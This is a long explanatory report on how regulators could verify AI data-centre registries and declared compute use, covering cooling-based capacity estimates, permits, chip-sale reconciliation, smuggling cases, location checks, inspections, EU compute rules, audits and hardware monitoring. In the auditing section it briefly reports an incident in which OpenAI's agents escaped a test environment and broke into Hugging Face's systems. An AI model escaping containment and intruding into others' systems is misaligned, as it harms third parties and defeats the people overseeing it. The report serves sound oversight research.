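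A finished building changes less than one under construction, so it is harder to tell whether it is in use. Moving fans can leave coloured traces in a satellite image, and Epoch AI used such traces as evidence that a building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia was operating in August 2026. Thermal images taken by drones can also show that a site is running, but the heat doesn't identify the machines.

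### From cooling equipment to computing capacity

To estimate a site's capacity, Epoch AI's researchers first identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and calculate the power of the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

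The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The researchers then use the IT power to estimate the number of chips. If they don't know the type of chip, they assume the owner installed chips it had bought about three months earlier.

Some of these estimates can be compared with other figures.

| Site | Estimate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google building in Omaha, Nebraska | 210.5 MW of cooling, from seven towers | About 212 MW, from the water flow in a permit |
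| Abilene, each building | 139 to 190 MW of total power, from six sources | Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most reliable figure |
| Colossus, Memphis | Roughly 200 to 500 MW of total power | 300 MW published |
| Microsoft's Fairwater site, Wisconsin | 1.5 GW, using the wrong type of cooling | Unrealistic for a building of its size |

In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its model's estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other reference figure, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. These results are encouraging, but they are not an independent test, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same data. Their further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

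When the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true figure is usually between 71 and 140. If the owner had reported 80 megawatts, a regulator would have no reason to object, but a report of 50 would justify an inspection. Computing capacity is more uncertain, since the same power can supply chips of very different speeds. The method also doesn't work at all for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

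The coverage of Epoch AI's data-centre map has grown quickly. At its launch in November 2025, the 13 American sites on it held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 per cent of those delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the map had 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By the end of November it had 99 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The latest coverage estimate, for 3 December, is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

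Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, has concentrated on the United States, and gives priority to large sites, so the missing half is not a measure of secrecy. It warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing and that together they could hold a lot of compute. This is a problem for the American AI drafts, because sites well below 100 megawatts can reach the drafts' threshold with recent chips. As chips improve, more of the sites that must report will be small enough that people looking at images are likely to miss them.

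### Permits and electricity records

Building a data centre leaves a paper trail. Most sites in the United States need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity is a rough guide to its peak demand. Some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup power, so this total would understate their demand. An application may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

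A permit describes what a company plans to build, and the plan can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Local governments also differ in what they publish, and outside the United States an analyst may find nothing.

Permits are most useful in combination with pictures. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. Neither the permits nor the photographs alone would have revealed the discrepancy. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

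The city's utility also marked two of the site's substations on a published satellite image and gave their capacities as 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation that appeared later was about the same size as the larger one, so an analyst could guess that it would supply another 150 megawatts. The utility then confirmed that xAI had asked for an additional 150 megawatts, for a total of 300.

A regulator with access to utility records could look up how much grid power a site uses. The large-load registries that grid bodies are setting up could provide the most dependable list of sites to compare with an AI registry. But a site with its own turbines may use more power than the grid supplies, so the regulator would need its generator permits too. Electricity records also don't show whether a site has AI chips, so someone would have to ask the owner or inspect the site.

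### Comparing chip sales with declared stocks

Chip sales provide a check that doesn't depend on finding buildings. If manufacturers have sold far more chips in a country than its data-centre operators declare, some chips are unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect and many small sites might be used together as one.

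Comparing the chips delivered with the chips declared takes more than one subtraction, because chips can be missing from declarations for innocent reasons. Suppose a country's buyers received 500,000 identical chips a year ago.

| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold into the country | 500,000 |
| Lawfully exported again | − 30,000 |
| In transit or in warehouses | − 20,000 |
| Failed and removed | − 2,000 |
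| Held by owners too small to report (estimate) | − 60,000 |
| **Expected in declared facilities** | **388,000** |
| Declared | 350,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **38,000** |

The failure figure assumes that about 0.45 per cent of chips are replaced each year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) takes this rate from a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre. Even if chips failed five times as often, the unexplained total would fall only to about 30,000. The estimate for small owners affects the total more. If it is wrong by up to 20,000 in either direction, the unexplained total could be anything from 18,000 to 58,000.

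If these chips were H100s, 50,000 would be enough to put one site above the threshold in the AI drafts, with performance measured at 8-bit precision. The regulator could not rule out a missing facility of that size, but the gap could equally be many small clusters or paperwork errors. The calculation gives officials a reason to investigate and a rough idea of how many chips to look for, but it doesn't show them where to look.

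The accuracy of using chip sales to find unreported facilities depends on the sales records. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, and others reach users through server manufacturers, distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors but many small resellers worldwide, so chips become harder to trace with each sale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate this method's effectiveness as low if used alone, because documents can be false.

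Existing American export records show how many chips a company has shipped over time, but not how many a data centre holds now. One group of specially authorised foreign data centres must keep inventories and report twice a year. Extending that duty to others would make it much easier to compare chips shipped with chips held. Google and Amazon also install many of their own chips without selling them, so a regulator would need the manufacturer's production figures for those.

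Public data are too rough for this kind of accounting. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A 5 per cent error in that total would be 750,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch AI attributes to the whole of Prometheus.

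### How many chips have gone missing

Smuggling cases give some evidence of how well sellers track their chips. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China. He had long denied this (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether the company was diverting chips. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and in June 2025 it put the company on a no-sell list. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia knew who had bought the chips but couldn't be sure where they all were, and a regulator relying on Nvidia's sales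 records would have had the same problem.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion of chips indisputable but its exact volume unknown. Individual cases give a minimum. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian company in six months. At the same price per chip, about $37,500, the $2.5 billion smuggling ring described in the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* would have handled around 67,000 chips.

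This conversion is crude, since prices vary and buyers usually pay for whole servers. But 67,000 H100s would be enough for a cluster above the threshold in the American drafts, and would be less than half a per cent of the world total in January 2026. Sellers could therefore know where nearly all AI chips are and still lose track of enough for a large cluster. In a much bigger case, at the manufacturing stage, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, so records that counted those chips correctly would still have named the wrong customer.

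Smuggling also affects where a discrepancy appears. If a company in Singapore bought 100,000 chips and can show inspectors only 70,000, the shortfall appears in Singapore's accounts. The country that received the other 30,000 shows no discrepancy, because the sellers never recorded a sale there. Anyone checking whether one country's registry is complete therefore has to compare sales and declarations across many countries.

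### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is. A server at a known location sends it a message, the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

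Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply after 8 milliseconds:

300 km per millisecond × 8 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,200 km

The chip can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or parts of Indonesia. The limit of 1,200 kilometres assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip can't be farther away than that. It is probably much closer, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and the chip needs time to answer.

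A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres from the server, a range that includes both Singapore and Hong Kong, or it could be next door on a congested network. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, the method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls.

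A location check would work best in a facility registry as a check on declared chips. If an owner declares 100,000 chips and 97,000 respond from the right area, the owner has to explain the other 3,000. But the method can't distinguish two buildings in the same city, and it works only for chips that are switched on, connected and known to the server. It also doesn't show who is using the chips, so it wouldn't detect remote use. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, mentioned reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

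Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which combines signal delay with other data from the servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring newer cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, a very small part of the world's stock.

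The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. The text published by the House Select Committee on China would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. Signal delay might not be the only way to comply, since the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept control of the chips. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

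The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia's use of Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's claim hard to defend, at least for the basic technique. The industry's other worry, that tracking will make foreign customers trust it less, is more plausible.

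The bill now has a good chance of passing. A House committee approved it unanimously in March, and on 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. But a law about exports would not help officials find an unreported cluster in Texas. A domestic registry would need its own legal basis for collecting chips' locations.

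### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can establish which chips are in the building, which no image or meter shows. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the owner sends an inventory with serial numbers and a plan of the racks, and the inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list. The inspectors should also check that the equipment works and that the people showing them round are who they say they are. These precautions are necessary. In 2026, American prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China and had staged an inspection.

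A sample can be surprisingly small. If 5 per cent of the chips on an inventory are missing, inspectors who check 60 at random have a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one gap:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only 1 per cent of the chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 to be likely to find a missing one. The same arithmetic applies to a cheaper method, in which officials name serial numbers and the owner must deliver those chips to an American embassy or trade office within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, whereas CSET considers signal-delay checks more robust than inspections by post. CSET would combine signal-delay checks with visits to investigate anything suspicious. That seems the better use of a small inspectorate, because a visit can also reveal undeclared chips, while a request for a chip tests only one serial number.

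Sampling declared sites can reveal that chips are missing from one of them, but not that a site was left off the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons programme there in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After this failure, it began to consider everything it could learn about a country's nuclear capabilities. An AI inspectorate would likewise need to use utility records, satellite images and unexplained chip sales to choose some of the sites it visits, and it would need legal authority to enter buildings whose owners had reported nothing.

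Insiders may be the best source on a site too small to stand out in any of these records. Electricians, technicians and delivery companies will know about a room full of AI chips even if it looks like an ordinary office from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistle-blower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims. A tip can give inspectors an address to check, which a sales comparison does not provide. But nobody can calculate how likely an insider is to come forward, so a year without tips is weak evidence that a registry is complete.

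## Whether records can confirm reported compute use

Once a regulator has found a data centre, the easiest evidence to obtain about how its chips were used is in records the operator already has: job logs, bills, and the developer's own estimate of how much computation a model took. The regulator can use these records to set an upper limit on the computation done at a site and to catch careless misreporting. They are much weaker evidence if the company that keeps them wants to conceal how it used the chips.

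### Two ways to estimate a training run

Developers need a way to tell whether a model has passed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two. The first starts from the hardware and multiplies the chips' combined capacity by utilisation and time. The second starts from the model:

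training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the chips multiply by every parameter and add up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six. The formula holds for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their developers should count only the ones used.

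Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The run takes 35 days on 10,000 H100s, and the chips' own counters show that they worked at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. The model formula gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware formula gives a third more:

10,000 × 3.02 million seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two results fall on either side of the European threshold, yet both can be correct. To save memory, developers often let the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If the chips repeat the whole first pass through the model, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, which accounts for the entire difference.

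Engineers therefore use two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation counts each necessary operation once, and hardware FLOP utilisation also counts the repeats, as Baker and colleagues explain. In this example, the first is 30 per cent and the second is 40 per cent. The European Commission (2025) lets companies leave out calculations repeated to save memory, so this company could report 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

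An example in the Commission's annex, "Model H", is harder to reconcile. It has a billion parameters and took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For the model formula to give the same answer, the developer would have had to use about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest number in the annex. With that highest number, 36 trillion, the formula gives 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which corresponds to a utilisation of only 16 per cent. Either the Commission's utilisation assumption was much too high or the chip-hours included work other than the main run. An official with only one of the two estimates would not have noticed the discrepancy.

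The model formula can also miss much of the computation. Companies increasingly train models on text generated by other models, and they often keep only the best samples. The Commission says that if a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of computation and training on the ten takes 60. A developer who applied the formula only to the training would leave out more than three-quarters of the total.

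### What companies must tell the Commission

A developer must make its first compute estimate before the main training run starts. If it expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it expects to stay below that threshold, it must keep track of its compute in case the total rises later. The notification should give the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how the developer estimated it.

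The company may use any method that, in its own best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. That margin is reasonable for a forecast, but it means that a company whose model really took 10²⁵ operations could estimate 7.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith and conclude that it was below the threshold and had nothing to report.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, while the American drafts left that question open. But it excludes several kinds of work that others would include. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned work lets developers hide much of what went into a model.

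| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Failed experiments with discarded results | Leave out | Count if they were part of the project |
| Training a "teacher" model whose answers train the new one | Leave out | Count |
| Generating private training data | Count, including discarded samples | Count |
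| Starting from another company's open model | Count its training | Leave out |
| Safety tests | Leave out | Leave out if they only reduce risks to society |

Leaving out the teacher model is the most serious omission, because it lets developers use distillation to stay below the threshold. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 partly learned. They say an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines did count teacher models.

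Leaving out repeated calculations is easier to defend, since they add nothing to what a model can do. But it makes the reported figure harder to compare with a data centre's records, because every operation, including the repeats, uses chip time and electricity. Companies could avoid this problem by reporting two totals, one for the operations the model needed and one for those the chips performed.

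All of this relies heavily on self-reporting. The Commission's list of information for a notification does not include job logs, invoices or the site where the run took place, so an official could not match the notification to a facility report. Officials get more information when a company argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, because the Commission strongly advises such a company to state the number of parameters and training examples. Those numbers are nearly enough to apply the model formula, and it would make sense to ask every company for them.

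The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines give companies a reason to take care over their estimates, but the Commission would still need evidence that an estimate was wrong.

### Auditing a cloud provider's records

When a developer rents its chips, the infrastructure provider has a second set of records. Avellar and Grunewald propose using these records in a "compute provisioning audit", which measures how much compute a provider has supplied to each customer. They designed the audit for export controls. For example, the US government could let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it supplied no more than a set amount of compute to certain customers. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, so there was no such limit to enforce. The audit would also suit a domestic registry.

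The provider first collects its allocation logs, which record the chips each customer had and when. It also collects bills or usage records and any measurements of utilisation or power. It then applies the hardware formula to each customer. If the provider hasn't measured utilisation, it can use a standard assumption or infer a figure from power consumption. It totals all the customer's jobs and compares their chip-hours with the number billed. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor.

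The comparison with the bill might look like this for an invented customer that rented 10,000 H100s for a 30-day month.

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training run | 4,800,000 |
| Serving users | 1,500,000 |
| Experiments | 600,000 |
| **Total in the logs** | **6,900,000** |
| **Billed** | **7,200,000** |
| **Difference** | **300,000** |

Some difference between billed and reported hours is normal, because customers often reserve chips for days or months and pay for them even when they are idle. At 40 per cent utilisation, the missing hours would amount to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, far too little for a run above the European threshold. The bill is therefore enough to rule out such a run in those hours without anyone looking at the customer's code.

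However, the bill would be the same if the 1.5 million hours of "serving users" were really a second training run. It would also be the same if the provider halved the reported compute by entering 20 per cent utilisation instead of 40. An auditor who wants a safe upper limit on compute should ignore the claimed utilisation and use the highest plausible one.

Honest mistakes are also easy to make. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those inputs give nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and 22 per cent utilisation would have been enough to reach 10²⁶. An auditor should therefore ask for every input as well as the result.

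In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the provider carries out all four steps itself, so "audit" is too strong a word. To check the result, an outsider would have to compare the submitted figures with the original logs and invoices. Invoices are the better starting point, since the customer has its own copy and the provider's financial accounts depend on them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive. They suggest limiting it to customers that exceed a certain number of chip-hours in places with a high risk of forbidden uses.

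*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers billing records usable now, but a company that runs its own chips, as Meta does at Prometheus, doesn't bill itself for using them. An auditor there would have little to check the internal job logs against except chip purchases and electricity meter readings.

Avellar and Grunewald propose catching customers who split their work among several providers by having the providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Having the regulator add up the reports would be simpler, because competing providers would not have to show each other their customer lists.

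A combined total below the threshold is strong evidence that the developer did not train a model above it with those providers, but a total above the threshold is much weaker evidence that it did, because the developer may have trained several smaller models. Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast each customer can compute as well as how much compute it has used, since a customer with a very large cluster may be worth watching before its total is high. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same training run.

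### Accounting for everything a site did

A provisioning audit measures how much compute a customer received. Compute accounting, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the term, checks whether a data centre's declared jobs explain all the work its chips could have done. The operator keeps a register of every job. For a training run, this includes the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way, so that somebody could repeat the run. An inspector confirms as many entries as possible and subtracts the compute they used from the total the site's chips could have supplied. The site passes if too little is left for a forbidden training run.

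Repeated calculations complicate the subtraction of declared compute from the compute the chips performed. In the paper's example, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The remaining 5 × 10²⁴ might all be repeats, or the operator might have used some of it for a secret run.

Whether this gap matters depends on the rule. An inspector could rule out a second run above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Under the proposed treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴, nearly five runs at the limit could fit within the same gap. Knowing how the developer trained the model would help explain some of it. For a dense model, repeating the whole forward pass once adds a third to the computation, which would account for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ of the gap. The remaining 1.7 × 10²⁴ would still need an explanation, and it exceeds the treaty's limit for a single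 run.

Baker and colleagues offer a way to do the sum in chip-hours, which are easier to count than operations:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The inspector assumes that the operator ran the declared job efficiently, so that the operator can't claim to have spent more chip-hours on it than necessary. The 35-day run described above took 8.4 million chip-hours and needed 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If the inspector thinks a good engineering team could have reached 45 per cent model FLOP utilisation, the run accounts for only 5.6 million of those hours. A company that honestly reached only 30 per cent would have to explain the other 2.8 million, because a dishonest company could have used them for another 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

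The inspector can't solve this problem by choosing a different percentage, because a high one raises false alarms about honest companies and a low one leaves room for cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved in practice, and even helping slower operators become more efficient. Another option is to limit how many calculations an operator may repeat, which would narrow the gap but make training less efficient. Running a finished model normally involves no such repeats, so the limit would have little effect on sites that only serve users.

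Confirming reported compute use from records becomes harder as sites get larger. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its capacity, the Abilene site could perform about 10²⁷ operations in a month at 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak. An inspector would have to account for 99 per cent of those operations to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵, and 99.9 per cent to rule out one of 10²⁴. If 1 per cent went unexplained each month, the total would exceed 10²⁶ operations over a year.

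Nobody can estimate utilisation precisely from records. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. At the largest sites, compute accounting based on operators' records could therefore detect that a company had misdescribed a large part of its work, but it could not rule out a hidden training run just above the thresholds in current laws. It could also enforce a cap on research only roughly. If a company reported that research took 15 per cent of its compute and an auditor couldn't account for another 10 per cent, the true share might be as high as 25 per cent.

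### What an auditor would need

Many proposals assume that someone will check reported compute use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Five include reporting of compute use, and four of those five also include a way to audit declared training runs. The audit methods are cryptographic proofs and re-running parts of the declared work, both meant to work even if the inspector distrusts the operator. Ordinary bookkeeping gets little attention, although it is the only method a regulator could start using next year.

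*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a training compute figure as an example of a claim that outside auditors should verify, and it calls for "deep, secure access to non-public information". For compute, that means access to original job logs, invoices and chip inventories, not just the operator's summaries.

Companies may resist giving that much access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Under such terms, an auditor of compute records could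 confirm that the totals added up but might not see any logs that contradicted them.

Goyal and colleagues also tested how an auditor's resources affect the results, using small models they had trained for the purpose. More queries helped more than deeper access to the model when the task was to measure unfair treatment of a group, but deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another. Compute records are a different kind of evidence, but the second finding probably applies to them too, so an auditor who suspects deception should ask for the original logs before more totals.

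The auditor also has to be independent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that internal audits depend on the goodwill of the organisation that conducts them. An outside firm that the developer chooses and pays may not be much more independent. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau accredit auditors, but no such system exists. California's SB 27 would not require independent verification until October 2028.

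Two auditors with the same logs should also reach the same total, so they need common counting rules. Casper and colleagues would require a report that lists each activity separately, such as preparing data, the main training run or later fine-tuning. Each entry would give the activity's purpose, the calculation and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. They also want separate thresholds for money and compute, partly because an error or fraud in one figure might show up in the other. This would be especially useful for checking developers who own their chips, since their financial accounts could partly make up for the lack of rental bills.

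No independent audit of a company's compute use appears to have been published. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that verification still needed pilot programmes, among other things. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald classed provisioning audits as "novel", their term for methods not yet in use for export controls. They mention that G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, is developing a framework to make compute use more transparent, but report no results from it.

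In a small first trial, a provider and one of its customers could each report the same month's compute without seeing the other's figures, and an auditor with access to both sets of logs could find out why the figures differed. Repeating this with a dozen customers would give regulators their first measurement of how large discrepancies normally are when both parties report honestly. Auditors need that measurement to judge whether an unexplained 10 per cent discrepancy is suspicious.

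## Whether hardware and network evidence can confirm reported use

An auditor who compares job logs with invoices still has to trust the people who wrote them. A regulator that can't trust the operator needs evidence the operator doesn't control, such as a reading from a chip, a power cable or a network link. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first full design for collecting such evidence. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The design was meant to let governments detect large training runs that broke agreed rules, without making companies reveal their models or data.

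### Snapshots and random inspections

While a chip trains a model, its memory holds part of the model's weights. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments and copies those weights to the company's own storage. It also computes a hash of them, a short code that is always the same for the same data, changes if the data are altered, and can't be used to recover the data. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that the owner can't change, or sends it to a server the inspector trusts.

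Inspectors later choose chips at random from a directory of all the chips the company owns. Governments would compile this directory by tracking chips from the factory to each buyer. Inspectors confirm each chip's serial number, check for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the company must produce the stored snapshot and a "training transcript", which contains the training data in order, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors then test whether that training would have produced the snapshot. If so, they can use the transcript to determine how large the run was and whether it followed the rules. A company that refused to cooperate would look guilty, as it would in a financial audit.

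Sampling works because a large run needs many chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and an inspector wants to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second without ever waiting. The run then takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,820 chips for 30 days, which is 3.8 per cent of the company's stock. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in that time. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is therefore:

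0.038 × 0.95 ≈ 0.036

For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, the inspector needs to check:

log(1 − 0.90) ÷ log(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63 chips

At full utilisation, the inspector would have to check about 770 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days. Real training is less efficient. At 40 per cent utilisation, the company would need two and a half times as many chips for the run, so 25 inspections every 30 days would be enough. A larger stock requires more inspections. If Abilene's million or so H100-equivalents were all H100s, the inspector would have to check about 630 every 30 days under Shavit's assumptions.

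The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. A snapshot taken before a forbidden run passes the limit could also have come from a lawful run, so only later snapshots count as evidence. An inspector could extend the guarantee to runs at the real limit by setting the inspection limit at half of it and checking about twice as many chips.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Those chips would have about twice the total computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated for the world in January 2026, but the world's capacity is growing quickly.

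The design faces harder problems than the arithmetic. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. Companies also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips a company allowed the inspector to monitor. Shavit also left open how to ensure that no false transcript could pass the test.

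### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and earlier research to describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Any one layer, if complete, could be enough to check compliance, so a government with several would not depend on a single technology.

| Layer | What it observes | What the inspector must trust | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
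|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Code and data that the chips record and sign | The chips' designers, makers and security features | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps, and access to the data in unencrypted form | Could suit existing machines, but the best versions need redesigned hardware |
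| Physical sensors | Power draw, temperature and similar readings | The sensors, and separate chips for re-running declared work | Could suit existing machines, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistle-blower programmes | What staff choose to report | That somebody who knows will speak | Ready to introduce; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Answers, and contradictions between them | That people will struggle to keep up a shared lie | Simple and well established; effectiveness unclear |
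| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | The country that collects it | Well established; hard for other countries to confirm |

Chips that record their own work would give the most precise evidence, but they are the hardest to trust. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

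Separate taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because engineers can design them for security alone. But network taps must handle large amounts of data. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to keep only a sample or analyse the data as they passed. Connections between individual chips are about ten times faster and often use proprietary technology.

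The three layers that rely on people need no new equipment, and a secret project would have to involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues recognise that fewer people may know about a project as AI takes over more of the work, which would weaken this kind of evidence.

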